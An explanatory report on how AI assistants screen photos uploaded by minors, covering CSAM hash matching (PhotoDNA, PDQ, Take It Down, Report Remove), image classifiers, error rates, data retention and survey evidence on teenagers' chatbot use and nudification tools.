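# Moderating images that minors upload to AI assistants

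## How an AI assistant checks a photo sent by a child

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that accepts pictures as well as text. Minors (people under 18) can use one for schoolwork, health worries or questions about themselves, and sending a photo is often quicker than writing a description. Moderation is how the company checks such a picture and decides whether to answer, refuse, offer help, keep the file or report it. The most serious decisions concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images or videos that sexually depict a minor. The most specialised moderation tools are designed to detect CSAM and are of little use for most of what a child might send.

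Suppose a 14-year-old sends an assistant three pictures in one evening. The first is a maths worksheet, and the child asks for help with question 4. The second shows a cut on the forearm, and the child asks whether it needs stitches. The third is a mirror selfie with the question "do I look okay?"

### The path of an uploaded picture

The app first copies each picture to the company's servers. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, the ChatGPT app for Mac can start uploading a screenshot before the user sends the message. If a child attaches a picture and then decides not to send it, the company may already have a copy.

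The service can then run several checks, some at the same time. The simplest is hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of the upload, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already identified as CSAM. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same after someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits a picture. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company's hashes come from its child safety team and from the vetted library of Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection software. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, also runs hash matching on images that people upload to its own services.

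None of the 14-year-old's pictures should match. The worksheet and the cut are not CSAM, and the selfie, whatever it shows, was taken minutes ago, too recently for anyone to have put it on a list. A match would be possible if the child instead sent an older nude picture that they had already registered with Take It Down. This service, run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), lets people submit fingerprints of sexual images that show them as minors. OpenAI wrote in a letter published by US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office that it applies the Take It Down filter to all image uploads, except those from customers who meet strict conditions for an exemption.

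For a new picture, which is on no list, the service has to rely on a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely an image is to belong to a category. Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference*, a software vendor's manual, gives an example output of 0.98 for CSAM, 0.01 for pornography and 0.01 for "other". The worksheet should score almost entirely as "other", and so should the cut, because none of Hive's three categories covers injuries. An ordinary clothed selfie should also score as "other", but a beach photo could fall somewhere in between, since the model has to estimate both how sexual the picture is and how old the person looks. The service then flags any image that reaches a set score, called the threshold. A picture that scores 0.6 is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9, so one product can be stricter than another that uses the same classifier.

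OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation describes a general model that scores text and images for harmful content. A model of this kind is the most likely to detect a photo of a self-harm cut. OpenAI warns developers that the model's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so the model does not replace a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Some services add a slower second check. OpenAI has an internal model, Safety Reasoner, that checks content against a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what this model assesses, because running it takes time and computing power. In some circumstances, the slower model runs alongside the conversation, so the user gets a quick reply and OpenAI can still intervene afterwards. The weakness of this design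 is that the reasoning model may never assess the photo of the cut if the fast classifier gives it a low score.

Separately from these filters, the assistant's own model processes the picture together with the typed question and the earlier messages, and it produces text without applying a threshold. For the worksheet, this is the step that matters, because the model reads question 4 and explains the method. For the cut, a sensible reply would cover first aid and when a wound needs a doctor, and perhaps include a question about how it happened. The selfie is harder to answer well, even if the child is fully dressed. OpenAI prohibits using its services to shame a minor's body or appearance, or to promote unhealthy dieting to minors. A careless answer to "do I look okay?" could do either, and a CSAM classifier would not detect the problem because it scores only the photo.

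When a classifier flags problematic content, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and it may also stop the user from sharing the chat. It bans accounts only in "a very limited set of circumstances", according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. For CSAM, OpenAI wrote in its 2025 description of the system that its child safety team reports every instance to NCMEC and immediately bans the associated account. According to the same description, expert human reviewers look only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. So nobody at the company would normally look at the worksheet, and nobody would look at the cut unless a classifier flagged it or a user reported the chat.

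In November 2026 OpenAI added a milder step for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a warning that explains the consequences and points users to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

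A photo sent to an AI assistant usually remains stored after the conversation ends. ChatGPT keeps a chat until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then erases it within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the data or a legal exception applies, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also reserves the right to keep data longer for security reasons. The photo may remain even after the chat is erased, because ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* tells users who want the file removed to delete the saved copy as well. A 14-year-old who regrets sending a selfie and deletes only the chat could easily leave a copy behind.

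### Who is sending, what the picture shows, and what to do

A service has to work out who is sending a picture, what the picture shows, and what to do about it. It needs different tools for each of these questions, and answering one correctly does not answer the others. People who argue about these systems often confuse the three.

Hash matching and image classifiers check only the picture. To find out whether the sender is a minor, a service can ask for a date of birth, check an identity document or use age prediction, which estimates from an account's behaviour and details whether its user is under 18. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page lists classifiers and hash matching as ways to identify content that breaks the rules, and separately lists age prediction as a way to give younger users extra safeguards.

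An image *of* a minor is different from an image *from* a minor. A child's photo of a worksheet comes from a minor but shows nobody, while a father's photo of his baby's rash shows a minor but comes from an adult. A child's mirror selfie is both, but the image alone does not establish that the person in the mirror is the account holder. Most detection tools deal only with images *of* minors, so a CSAM classifier would give a nude picture the same score whether the sender was the child who took it, a frightened classmate who had received it, or an adult who had extorted it.

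The sender's likely age also depends on which product receives the photo. Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to people aged 18 and over, so a 14-year-old who uses them is breaking the terms of use. Other companies can build products for minors on the same models, but Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* requires them to add further safeguards. In a homework app, for example, the developer controls the design and the flow of content, so the checks on a photo may be stronger or weaker than in the assistant's own app.

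How a service responds is a matter of policy, and the nude selfie is the difficult case. A minor who took the picture of themselves, freely or under pressure, may be a victim, yet the picture can still count as CSAM. OpenAI's reporting and banning rule, published in 2025, covers any user who uploads CSAM, and the company set out no separate treatment for children who upload their own pictures. Its advice to developers is gentler. If a user discloses that sexual images of them are on a service open to children, OpenAI recommends sending them to Take It Down or, in the UK, Report Remove, where children can ask for such images to be removed or blocked. If a child is in immediate danger, it recommends that the developer refer the case to emergency services and tell the child how to reach them. A US company that knows of apparent CSAM has a legal duty to report it, but can still offer help. Because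 OpenAI's advice depends on what the child has said, however, a child who uploads an image without explanation may be reported and banned without being offered help.

### Measuring the mistakes

Any threshold produces mistakes, and three terms describe them. Precision is the share of flagged images that really belong to the category. Recall is the share of images in the category that the system flags. A false positive is a harmless image that the system flags anyway. Take an invented service that receives 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are CSAM:

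| | CSAM | Not CSAM | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,720 | 99,730 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is 90 out of 270, or about 33%. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than two in every thousand harmless pictures, but harmless pictures so heavily outnumber harmful ones that two out of three flags are false positives.

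The same classifier would have much higher precision on a balanced test set. With 1,000 CSAM images and 1,000 harmless ones, the same error rates would give 900 correct flags and about two false ones, a precision above 99%. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, which makes free safety software, says of the documentation for OpenAI's new CSAM classifier that precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. ROOST adds that a detection signal "is only the beginning", since trained reviewers still have to assess what the system flags.

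A higher threshold flags fewer harmless images but misses more CSAM. In the invented service, raising it might mean flagging 80 of the CSAM images and only 40 harmless ones. Precision would double to 67%, but the number of missed images would also double, from 10 to 20. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that safety teams need published error figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human review.

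A better classifier can improve precision without lowering recall. OpenAI estimated that its new tool would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing one while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, Newsroom America reported. In the table, that would cut 270 flags to about 140 and raise precision from 33% to 64%, with recall unchanged. But the estimate only compares the two tools, so it doesn't show how many abusive images both miss. Precision is relatively easy to check because reviewers can look through the flagged images. Measuring recall requires knowing what is in the unflagged images, or having a labelled collection of material that is a crime to possess in most countries. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that OpenAI could train and evaluate its classifier on images from past cases only through a partnership with NCMEC.

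A service can fail a child by missing danger, for example when it treats a picture as routine even though the child who sent it is being hurt or extorted. It can also fail by banning or reporting someone over a harmless picture.

### Why an assistant differs from a social network

Social networks, where a picture is usually a post, already use much of this technology. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, describes how classifiers there sort content into what should stay up, come down or go to a human reviewer. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a policy paper on minimum safety measures, recommends hashing, image classifiers or both for any service where people can store, send or create images, including generative AI services.

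Anyone who sees a post on a social network can report it or tell a parent, but a child normally sends a photo to an AI assistant in private. ChatGPT accepts reports from other people only about chats that somebody has shared, so for an ordinary conversation the service depends almost entirely on its own detection and on what the child chooses to write.

An assistant also replies to the picture, and the reply can cause further harm, whereas a social network is more or less finished once it removes a harmful picture. OpenAI has seen users upload CSAM and ask for detailed descriptions of it, and it uses hash matching and Thorn's classifier to stop the model from complying. An innocent picture can also lead to a harmful reply, as with the selfie and a remark about weight. But replying is also the assistant's main advantage over a network that only leaves posts up or takes them down, because the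 assistant can ask a question, explain how to clean a wound or give the number of a helpline.

Earlier messages can change what a picture means. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from a professional association for moderators, shows that context matters on social networks too, with the example of war footage, which a human rights group may use as documentation and a terrorist organisation as propaganda. In a conversation, the text often provides the context. A child could send the same photo of a cut with "I fell off my bike" or "I did it again", and a classifier that scores only the image will give both the same score. OpenAI uses what it calls "context-aware classifiers" alongside its image checks, which should help with abuse that unfolds over several messages. These classifiers cannot settle every case, because a child who is ashamed of self-harm may well write that they fell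 off their bike.

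## What surveys show about the pictures children send

Surveys give a fairly good idea of how many teenagers use AI assistants and what they use them for. They provide much less information about the pictures children send, because researchers usually ask about the purpose of a chat (homework, advice, fun) and not about what the child attached.

### What teenagers use assistants for

The most reliable US figures come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. The families belong to a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits at random, now mainly by postal address. The results therefore represent US teenagers better than surveys of people who volunteer for online panels,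 which are more common in this field.

Of all the teenagers, 64% used chatbots. Across the same group, 54% had used them for help with schoolwork, 42% to summarise an article, book or video, 38% to create or edit images or videos, and 12% for emotional support or advice. Among chatbot users alone, 59% had made or edited images or videos, and 18% had sought emotional support or advice. Only 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, so a survey that relied on parents would substantially undercount use.

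None of Pew's published questions is about uploading photos. The closest is the question about images, but a teenager could answer yes after either typing a request for a picture of a dragon or uploading a selfie to change its background. Similarly, the 43% who had used a chatbot to solve a maths problem for school may have typed the problem or photographed it. Pew notes that it has held back some of its questions, so it may have unpublished data on uploads.

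Schoolwork generally ranks at or near the top in other surveys that sort use by purpose. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* (Yap, Orben and colleagues, 2026) found that 36.6% of 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 used generative AI for schoolwork at least weekly, more than for any other purpose. *Children's Media Lives 2026 Summary Report* (Revealing Reality, 2026), a British interview study, also found that schoolwork was the most common use, and that some children had AI complete whole homework tasks. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) describes a US survey in which nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds said they would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before a trusted adult. The worksheet is therefore probably the most typical of the 14-year-old's three pictures.

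There is less evidence on health and appearance. For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 teenage chatbot users in the US, Brazil and France. More than 30% of those in the US and Brazil frequently asked AI for advice on topics such as college planning and health, compared with 10–15% in France. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, found that growing numbers of children ask chatbots about their feelings, appearance or bodies. A photo would often make such a question easier to ask, but neither source reports how many children send one.

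### Help after online harm, and nude pictures

Thorn, the nonprofit whose detection tools OpenAI uses, surveys young people every year. Its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025*, published in July 2026, covers 1,003 US minors aged 9 to 17. Thorn recruited them through their parents from volunteer panels in November and December 2025. Of these minors, 67% had used an AI chatbot or companion, as had 60% of those aged 9 to 12. Among the users, 78% named ChatGPT, by far the most common, and another 3% named Claude, which Anthropic restricts to adults.

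Among the minors who used chatbots, 31% (about 21% of all minors in the survey) had asked for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them, and 26% had looked for information or advice about puberty or sexual health.

Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) reports that 15% of children who had had an online sexual interaction turned to AI afterwards, compared with 7% of those who had been through bullying or other uncomfortable contact online. Thorn's definition of an online sexual interaction includes receiving sexual messages, nude pictures or requests for a nude. About 27% of the sample, roughly 270 children, reported one. The 15% therefore represents only about 40 children, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

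Pictures are likely to matter in these conversations because the child may have a screenshot of the threat or the nude that somebody sent. In the same survey, 16% of minors said someone online had asked them for a nude, and 4% said someone had threatened to show a sexual image of them to make them do something. One in five of those who had an online sexual interaction told nobody about it. Thorn did not ask whether children who turned to a chatbot showed it any pictures.

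In Thorn's survey, about 9% of minors said they had sent or shared a nude photo or video of themselves (11% of the teenagers and 5% of the younger children). The true share may be higher, since Thorn warns that stigma can lead to under-reporting. The question covered sharing "directly with someone else or with your social media followers". A child who had shown a nude only to a chatbot could therefore answer no, so the 9% doesn't estimate how many children upload such pictures to assistants. A nude that a child uploads may also show someone else, since 16% of minors had seen or received a nude of someone from their school or community without that person's knowledge.

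### Two estimates of AI-made nudes

A nudification tool takes a photo of a clothed person and produces a fake nude. Pupils have used such tools on photos of classmates, and teenagers also use them on photos of themselves. Because the tools need a photo, surveys about them come closer than most to measuring uploads. However, many of these uploads go to specialised apps rather than general assistants, and the surveys' results differ widely.

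Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, found that 55.3% of 557 US teenagers had made at least one image of themselves with a nudification tool. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found that 8% of 1,314 teenagers had made AI-generated sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). Thorn's survey found that 2% of teenagers had made a deepfake nude of someone else.

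| | Steel | Common Sense Media | Thorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers aged 13–17 | 557 | 1,314 | 657 |
| Fieldwork | January 2025 | November–December 2025 | November–December 2025 |
| Sampling | Non-random panel with quotas | Several volunteer panels with quotas | Volunteer panels with quotas |
| What counts | Nudified images of oneself | AI-made nudes or sexual content, including of fictional people | Deepfake nudes of someone else |
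| Answer options | Five, from "never" to "on a regular basis" | Made it, know someone who has, both, neither, or not sure | Yes, no, or prefer not to say |
| Parental consent | Parents could read every question first | Parents read a consent form, then handed over their device | Parents had to consent |
| Result | 55.3% | 8% | 2% |

Some of these differences cannot explain the gap. Common Sense Media used the broader definition, which included revealing clothing and fictional characters, so its figure should be the higher one. Timing does not explain the gap either, because an earlier Thorn survey in 2024 also found that 2% of young people had made deepfake nudes of someone else. Thorn's question leaves out pictures of oneself, which might explain why its figure is below 8%, but Common Sense Media's question includes them.

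The need for parental consent could have biased the results a great deal. Steel's team showed the form and the questions to 9,098 parents, and only 967 agreed to let their child take part. Parents who agree to a survey about fake nudes may be unusually relaxed about the subject, or may already know of an incident. In the most extreme case, if 55.3% of the consenting parents' children had used the tools and none of the others had, the rate across all 9,098 families would be about 6%. That assumption is implausible, but it shows how much the low consent rate could have inflated the figure. Steel acknowledges the possible selection bias without estimating its size.

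The way the teenagers were surveyed may also have widened the gap between the two figures. Steel's team sent each teenager a separate anonymous link, whereas Common Sense Media's respondents used a device that a parent had just handed them, which might have made them less willing to admit to something. Teenagers in Steel's survey could also answer that they had done something only "once or twice", which is fairly easy to admit. However, Steel described the tools as software that shows what people "might look like without clothing", and some teenagers could have taken this to include body filters or clothes-fitting apps.

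The age check in Steel's survey excluded 264 of the 936 young people who agreed to start because they were outside the 13-to-17 range, although Qualtrics, the survey company, had chosen the families to fit it. Excluding more than one in four raises doubts about who the remaining respondents were. Careless answers could also have inflated the result, since four of the five answer options count as having made an image, which gives a respondent who picks at random an 80% chance of being counted. But they are unlikely to explain all of it. If the true rate were 8%, about two-thirds of the sample would have to answer at random to produce 55.3%, and the survey had checks to remove such people.

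Other surveys also suggest a lower number. McClain and colleagues found that 38% of teenagers had ever used a chatbot to create or edit images or videos. Nudification apps are different products, but it would be odd if more teenagers had used AI to undress pictures of themselves than had used a chatbot for pictures of any kind. Steel also found that 44% had shared a nudified image of themselves, four times the share of teenagers in Thorn's survey who had shared a nude of themselves.

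On balance, a figure nearer 8% is much more likely for US teenagers as a whole than 55.3%, which is not a credible estimate. The lower figure is still uncertain. Common Sense Media and Thorn worked with the same research company, Burson, in overlapping weeks, so any weakness in its panels could affect both surveys. Neither sample was random, and some teenagers will not have disclosed something that may be a crime.

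### The missing count of uploads

No known survey or chat-log study counts the photos of homework, injuries, bodies or faces that minors send to assistants, though one may exist. The large surveys described above do not report such a count.

The closest thing to such a survey is *Chat Debugging* (2026), a small study of students who used ChatGPT to find faults in electronic circuits during an exam. Students uploaded photos of both the circuit and the exam question in 2 of 5 chat logs from spring 2025 and 5 of 12 from that autumn, although the researchers had expected them to describe the circuits in words. The researchers suspect that time pressure and the convenience of a photo explain this. A child with a worksheet due tomorrow has much the same reasons to send a photo, but 17 logs from an electronics exam cannot show how often children do so.

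Existing surveys put an upper limit on how many children send some kinds of pictures. If Pew's figures are right, at most 43% of US teenagers have photographed a maths problem for a chatbot to solve for school. The surveys give no similar limit for photos of rashes or cuts, or for mirror selfies.

This gap makes it hard for outsiders to judge moderation. In the hypothetical service from the first section, with 100 CSAM images among 100,000 uploads, about a third of the classifier's flags were correct. With only 10 such images, about 5% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, and with 1,000, about 83%. Without knowing what minors upload, an outsider cannot tell which of these cases is closest to what happens on minors' accounts.

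The number of children affected by mistakes with ordinary pictures depends on how many children send them. If a service wrongly blocks 1% of injury photos, that could affect a handful of children a day or many thousands.

A survey could fill part of the gap by asking teenagers whether they have ever sent a photo to a chatbot and what it showed. This should work well for photos of homework but less well for nudes, which many would not admit to sending. Companies could provide better data because they hold the uploads. A service that already estimates users' ages and classifies their pictures could publish rough totals by category without releasing any images, although errors in either step would make the totals less accurate.

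## How hash matching works and how often it errs

Hash matching only finds copies of pictures that are already on a list. Researchers can measure some of its errors without knowing what minors upload, because the calculation is the same for a holiday photo as for an illegal one.

### Why an ordinary file hash is not enough

A computer stores a picture as a long string of numbers. An ordinary (cryptographic) file hash condenses that string into a short code. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the UK's communications regulator, describes an "avalanche effect", in which the smallest change to the file produces a completely different code. Two files with the same code are almost certainly identical, but if the codes differ, they don't show whether the files differ in one pixel or in everything.

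Ordinary hashes match only identical files, which nearly rules out false matches but makes them a poor way to find copies of photos. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline that finds CSAM online and works to remove it. According to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, altering a single pixel makes a file count as a completely different image. Most such changes are accidental. Suppose a nude of a classmate is shared in a group chat, and a 14-year-old uploads it to an assistant to ask what to do. If any app along the way shrank or compressed the file, its ordinary hash no longer matches the original's, although the picture looks the same.

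A perceptual hash records the rough pattern of light and dark in a picture. Ofcom illustrates the idea with a grid of 25 squares, but this example uses nine, with brightness values of 200, 190, 60, 180, 90, 50, 70, 40 and 30, where 0 is black and 255 is white. The average is about 101. Writing 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the others gives the hash 110100000. If compression then changes the fifth square from 90 to 104, the average rises to about 103 and the hash becomes 110110000. The two hashes differ in one of nine places, so their Hamming distance, which is the number of differing places, is 1. A small distance suggests that one picture is a copy of the other.

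### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

PDQ is a more refined version of the same idea. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced that anyone could use the algorithm, which the company (now Meta) had developed to detect harmful pictures. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* has a diagram of the stages, which are roughly these:

1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and keeps only the brightness of each pixel, not its colour.
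2. It blurs the result and shrinks it again to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail and much of the noise that compression adds.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform. This describes the 4,096 brightness values as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad ones (light at the top, dark at the bottom) to fine ones (thin stripes).
4. It keeps 256 of the broader patterns, with a number for the strength of each.
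5. It finds the median of those 256 numbers and writes 1 for each number above it and 0 for the rest.

PDQ produces a 256-bit hash, which can be written as 64 letters and digits, and a quality score, which is low for pictures with little detail. Ofcom explains that such pictures are more likely to match others by chance, so a service may disregard their hashes. A blurred close-up of a rash could well score low.

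To compare two pictures, the software counts how many of the 256 bits in their hashes differ. A common setting treats the pictures as a match if 31 or fewer bits differ. Raising this threshold flags more pictures, because less similar copies then count as matches, whereas raising a classifier's threshold flags fewer.

### What chance would predict

Suppose every bit were an independent coin toss. Two unrelated pictures would then differ in 128 of the 256 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A threshold of 31 would be 97 bits below the average, or about 12 standard deviations. The probability of two unrelated pictures coming that close would be about 1 in 10³⁷. A service could compare a billion uploads with 12 million listed hashes, making about 10¹⁶ comparisons, and expect no accidental match.

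Real photos are less random than coin tosses. People tend to hold the camera level and put a face near the middle, and a photographed worksheet is nearly always pale with dark lines. PDQ keeps the broad patterns of light and dark, so the hashes of pictures with the same layout can agree on far more bits than coin tosses would. Ofcom gives the example that very similar pictures of different hamburgers may match, while very different pictures of the same hamburger should not. People also often take several shots of a scene in a row, so many photos closely resemble others.

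### What researchers measured with PDQ

In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) tested PDQ and five other algorithms on one million photos from Flickr. They compared each photo with 50 others chosen at random, which gave about 50 million pairs. They also made modified copies of 250,000 photos and compared each copy with its original. The table converts some of their PDQ results into bits.

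| Comparison | Average distance | Standard deviation | Smallest and largest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two randomly chosen photos | 128 | 8.2 | 10 and 178 |
| A photo and a heavily compressed copy | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0 and 114 |
| A photo and a copy enlarged by half | 6.1 | 3.4 | 0 and 118 |
| A photo and its small Windows thumbnail | 18.5 | 7.2 | 0 and 124 |

For randomly chosen photos, the distances between hashes have almost exactly the average and spread they would have if coin tosses set every bit. Among 50 million pairs of coin-toss hashes, the smallest distance should be around 84, but McKeown and Buchanan measured one of 10, well inside a threshold of 31. The average is therefore a poor guide to the rare close pairs that cause false matches.

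That pair may not be a mistake. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates from the collection, so the two images could be versions of one photo or separate shots of the same scene. They reported the range of distances but not how many pairs fell below 31, so their results give no false-positive rate for PDQ at that setting. They concluded that PDQ's narrow spread makes chance matches unlikely, and called it "particularly strong in this regard".

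In another of their tests, adding the same visual element to unrelated photos lowered the average PDQ distance between them from 128 to about 123 bits. The closest of roughly 12.5 million such pairs still differed by 54 bits, so none would have matched at a threshold of 31.

A service has to allow some difference between hashes, because only 23% of the compressed copies and 2% of the enlarged ones had exactly the same PDQ hash as the original. With a threshold of 31 bits, it would find the typical copy easily. But each test included at least one copy whose hash differed from the original's by more than 110 bits, almost as much as an unrelated photo's would. Some copies would therefore be missed, but these single worst cases can't be used to estimate how often.

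### PhotoDNA and the one-in-a-trillion claim

PhotoDNA is older than PDQ and more widely used against CSAM. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed it in 2009, and companies need a licence to use it. Microsoft has published only an outline of how it works. The software converts a picture to greyscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each square.

Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructed how the software probably works. It shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks. For each block, it calculates four numbers that measure how strongly the brightness rises or falls from side to side and from top to bottom. This gives 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255.

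Because these are numbers, not single bits, counting differences would lose information. The usual method is to subtract each number from its counterpart, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. If all 144 numbers differed by 12, for example, the distance would be 144. Steinebach knew of no official threshold but suggests 150 to 175 as a good compromise.

His tests support that range. He compared 600 randomly selected photos with the rest of a collection of 160,000, which makes about 96 million pairs. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photo, so a match would have been correct. The next closest, at 221, appeared to be two shots from one series, so a threshold of 175 would have produced no false matches.

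Steinebach also used a deliberately difficult set of 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses. He found no false matches up to a threshold of 200. The share of photos that matched a different photo was 0.3% at a threshold of 225 and 19% at 500.

Misses were uncommon in ordinary use. Steinebach compressed 40,000 photos and measured how far each copy's hash was from the original's. By his figures, matching would miss about 1.7% of the copies at a threshold of 150 and about 0.8% at 175. This fits a claim, which he attributes to an NCMEC study, that PhotoDNA misses fewer than 2% of known images.

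The same study reportedly put the false-positive rate below one in a trillion. Steinebach doubts this figure and suspects that it mixes measurements with mathematical assumptions. His own test found no false matches in 96 million pairs, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the true rate could still be as high as about one in 32 million by the statistical rule of three.

It is also unclear whether the one-in-a-trillion rate is per upload or per comparison. If it is per upload, a service with a billion uploads should expect no false matches. If it is per comparison, checking each upload against 12 million hashes would produce a false match about once in 83,000 uploads, or around 12,000 times in a billion.

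The true figure could lie outside both of these cases. Steinebach warns that services may have to compare billions of pictures a day with lists far larger than his test collections, and may need a stricter threshold than he suggests. The available tests indicate that a false match on any one child's photo is very unlikely, but they do not justify banning an account before a person has looked at the picture.

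### Who makes the lists

Matching software needs a list of hashes to compare images against, and the software and list often come from different organisations. OpenAI tells developers that they need both, and recommends PhotoDNA, PDQ and Thorn's Safer for the software. Both must also use the same algorithm, since a PDQ hash cannot be compared with a PhotoDNA hash. Changing algorithms is therefore difficult for an organisation that has kept the hashes but not the images. The IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes one solution, in which safety companies can generate their own kind of hash from the IWF's images in a secure environment without storing the images.

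NCMEC's hash list is the largest with published figures. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a picture or video at least three times before adding it. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to receive them. Matching helps because people circulate the same images for years. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in material sent to NCMEC.

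The IWF's *All-time hash data* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, including 317,101 added that year. An assessor looks at every picture, and a separate team checks the assessments. In 2025, 54 member organisations subscribed to the list. The two totals cannot simply be added, because the same picture may be on both lists.

Companies also build their own hash lists. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company may add a hash to an internal collection when it identifies new CSAM, and it contributes hashes to NCMEC's database. Thorn's library, which OpenAI uses, is another source of hashes.

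Pictures of older teenagers are harder to add to the list. The IWF says its analysts easily find sexual images of 16- and 17-year-olds online, but must be certain that the person is under 18 before asking a website to remove one. They often depend on a police database of identified victims to confirm this. A nude image of an unidentified 17-year-old may therefore circulate widely without being added to the list.

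### How minors can list their own pictures

Take It Down is also open to adults, as long as they were under 18 in the picture. According to NCMEC's handout for young people (2026), a young person answers a few questions and selects the picture on their own device, which computes the hash. NCMEC receives only the hash and passes it to participating companies. Nobody views the picture, and the young person does not have to give a name.

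In 2025 NCMEC received more than 130,000 submissions to the service, covering over 273,000 pictures and videos. Because people submit anonymously, NCMEC cannot tell them whether a company has found a match. They also need a copy of the picture to register it, so a girl whose former boyfriend has the only copy cannot do so herself. NCMEC tells people in her position to contact its CyberTipline rather than download or share the picture to register it.

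Take It Down is attractive because a child's pictures never leave their phone, but this also means that NCMEC's analysts cannot check them. The analysts do check every picture on NCMEC's main list. If someone selects a harmless holiday photo for Take It Down by mistake, nobody at NCMEC will notice. A match with the Take It Down list is therefore weaker evidence of CSAM than a match with the main list, and a company should look at the picture before acting.

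It is also uncertain how well the service finds modified copies. NCMEC tells users on its *Take It Down* website that the hash can identify "an exact copy" of a picture. If NCMEC means this literally, the service will find fewer copies than perceptual matching could.

Children who use Report Remove, a British service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, send the picture itself. IWF analysts look at it and create a hash only if it meets the legal threshold, which makes these hashes more trustworthy than hashes of pictures nobody has checked. According to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, the service received 1,894 reports in 2025 and acted on 1,175 of them. Some children would find it unbearable to let a stranger see the picture, but those who use the service can also talk to a counsellor.

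Both services can help with faked nudes. In 2025, 21% of reports to Report Remove involved faked imagery, and the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) reports that analysts confirmed more faked pictures in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Once a fake is on a list, software can match copies of it like any other picture.

Ofcom notes that researchers have used perceptual hashes to produce images that resemble the originals, although they could not recover the originals completely. Steinebach adds that it is unclear how much of the resemblance comes from the hash and how much from the pictures used to train the reconstruction software. NCMEC's assurance to young people that nobody can recreate a picture from its hash is therefore too simple for perceptual hashes. Registering a nude is still much safer than leaving it to circulate,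 but the companies that receive these hashes need to keep them secure.

### How OpenAI uses the Take It Down list

Take It Down works only on services that choose to take part. In a letter, U.S. senators asked technology companies whether they would join (U.S. Senate, 2024). Park (2024), a policy executive at OpenAI, replied that December with the commitment described earlier, to filter all image uploads except those from exempt customers.

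The commitment covers more than the ChatGPT app. But this information comes from the company itself and is now two years old, and Park did not explain the requirements for an exemption, how many customers met them or how closely an upload had to resemble a registered picture. A child who uses an app built by an exempt customer would not have this protection unless the developer ran a similar check.

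The filter can also affect a child who uploads a picture they registered themselves, perhaps to ask for advice about a threat. NCMEC warns users not to post a registered picture on social media because the platform may block their account, and uploading it to an assistant carries a similar risk. The hash contains no information about who registered the picture.

### What matching cannot do

Hash matching can only find copies of pictures that somebody has already listed. A new nude selfie will not match, even if the same child has registered a dozen others, because the software compares whole pictures and does not recognise people. It can also miss altered copies of listed pictures.

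Like a classifier that scores only the image, hash matching takes no account of the conversation or of who is sending the picture.

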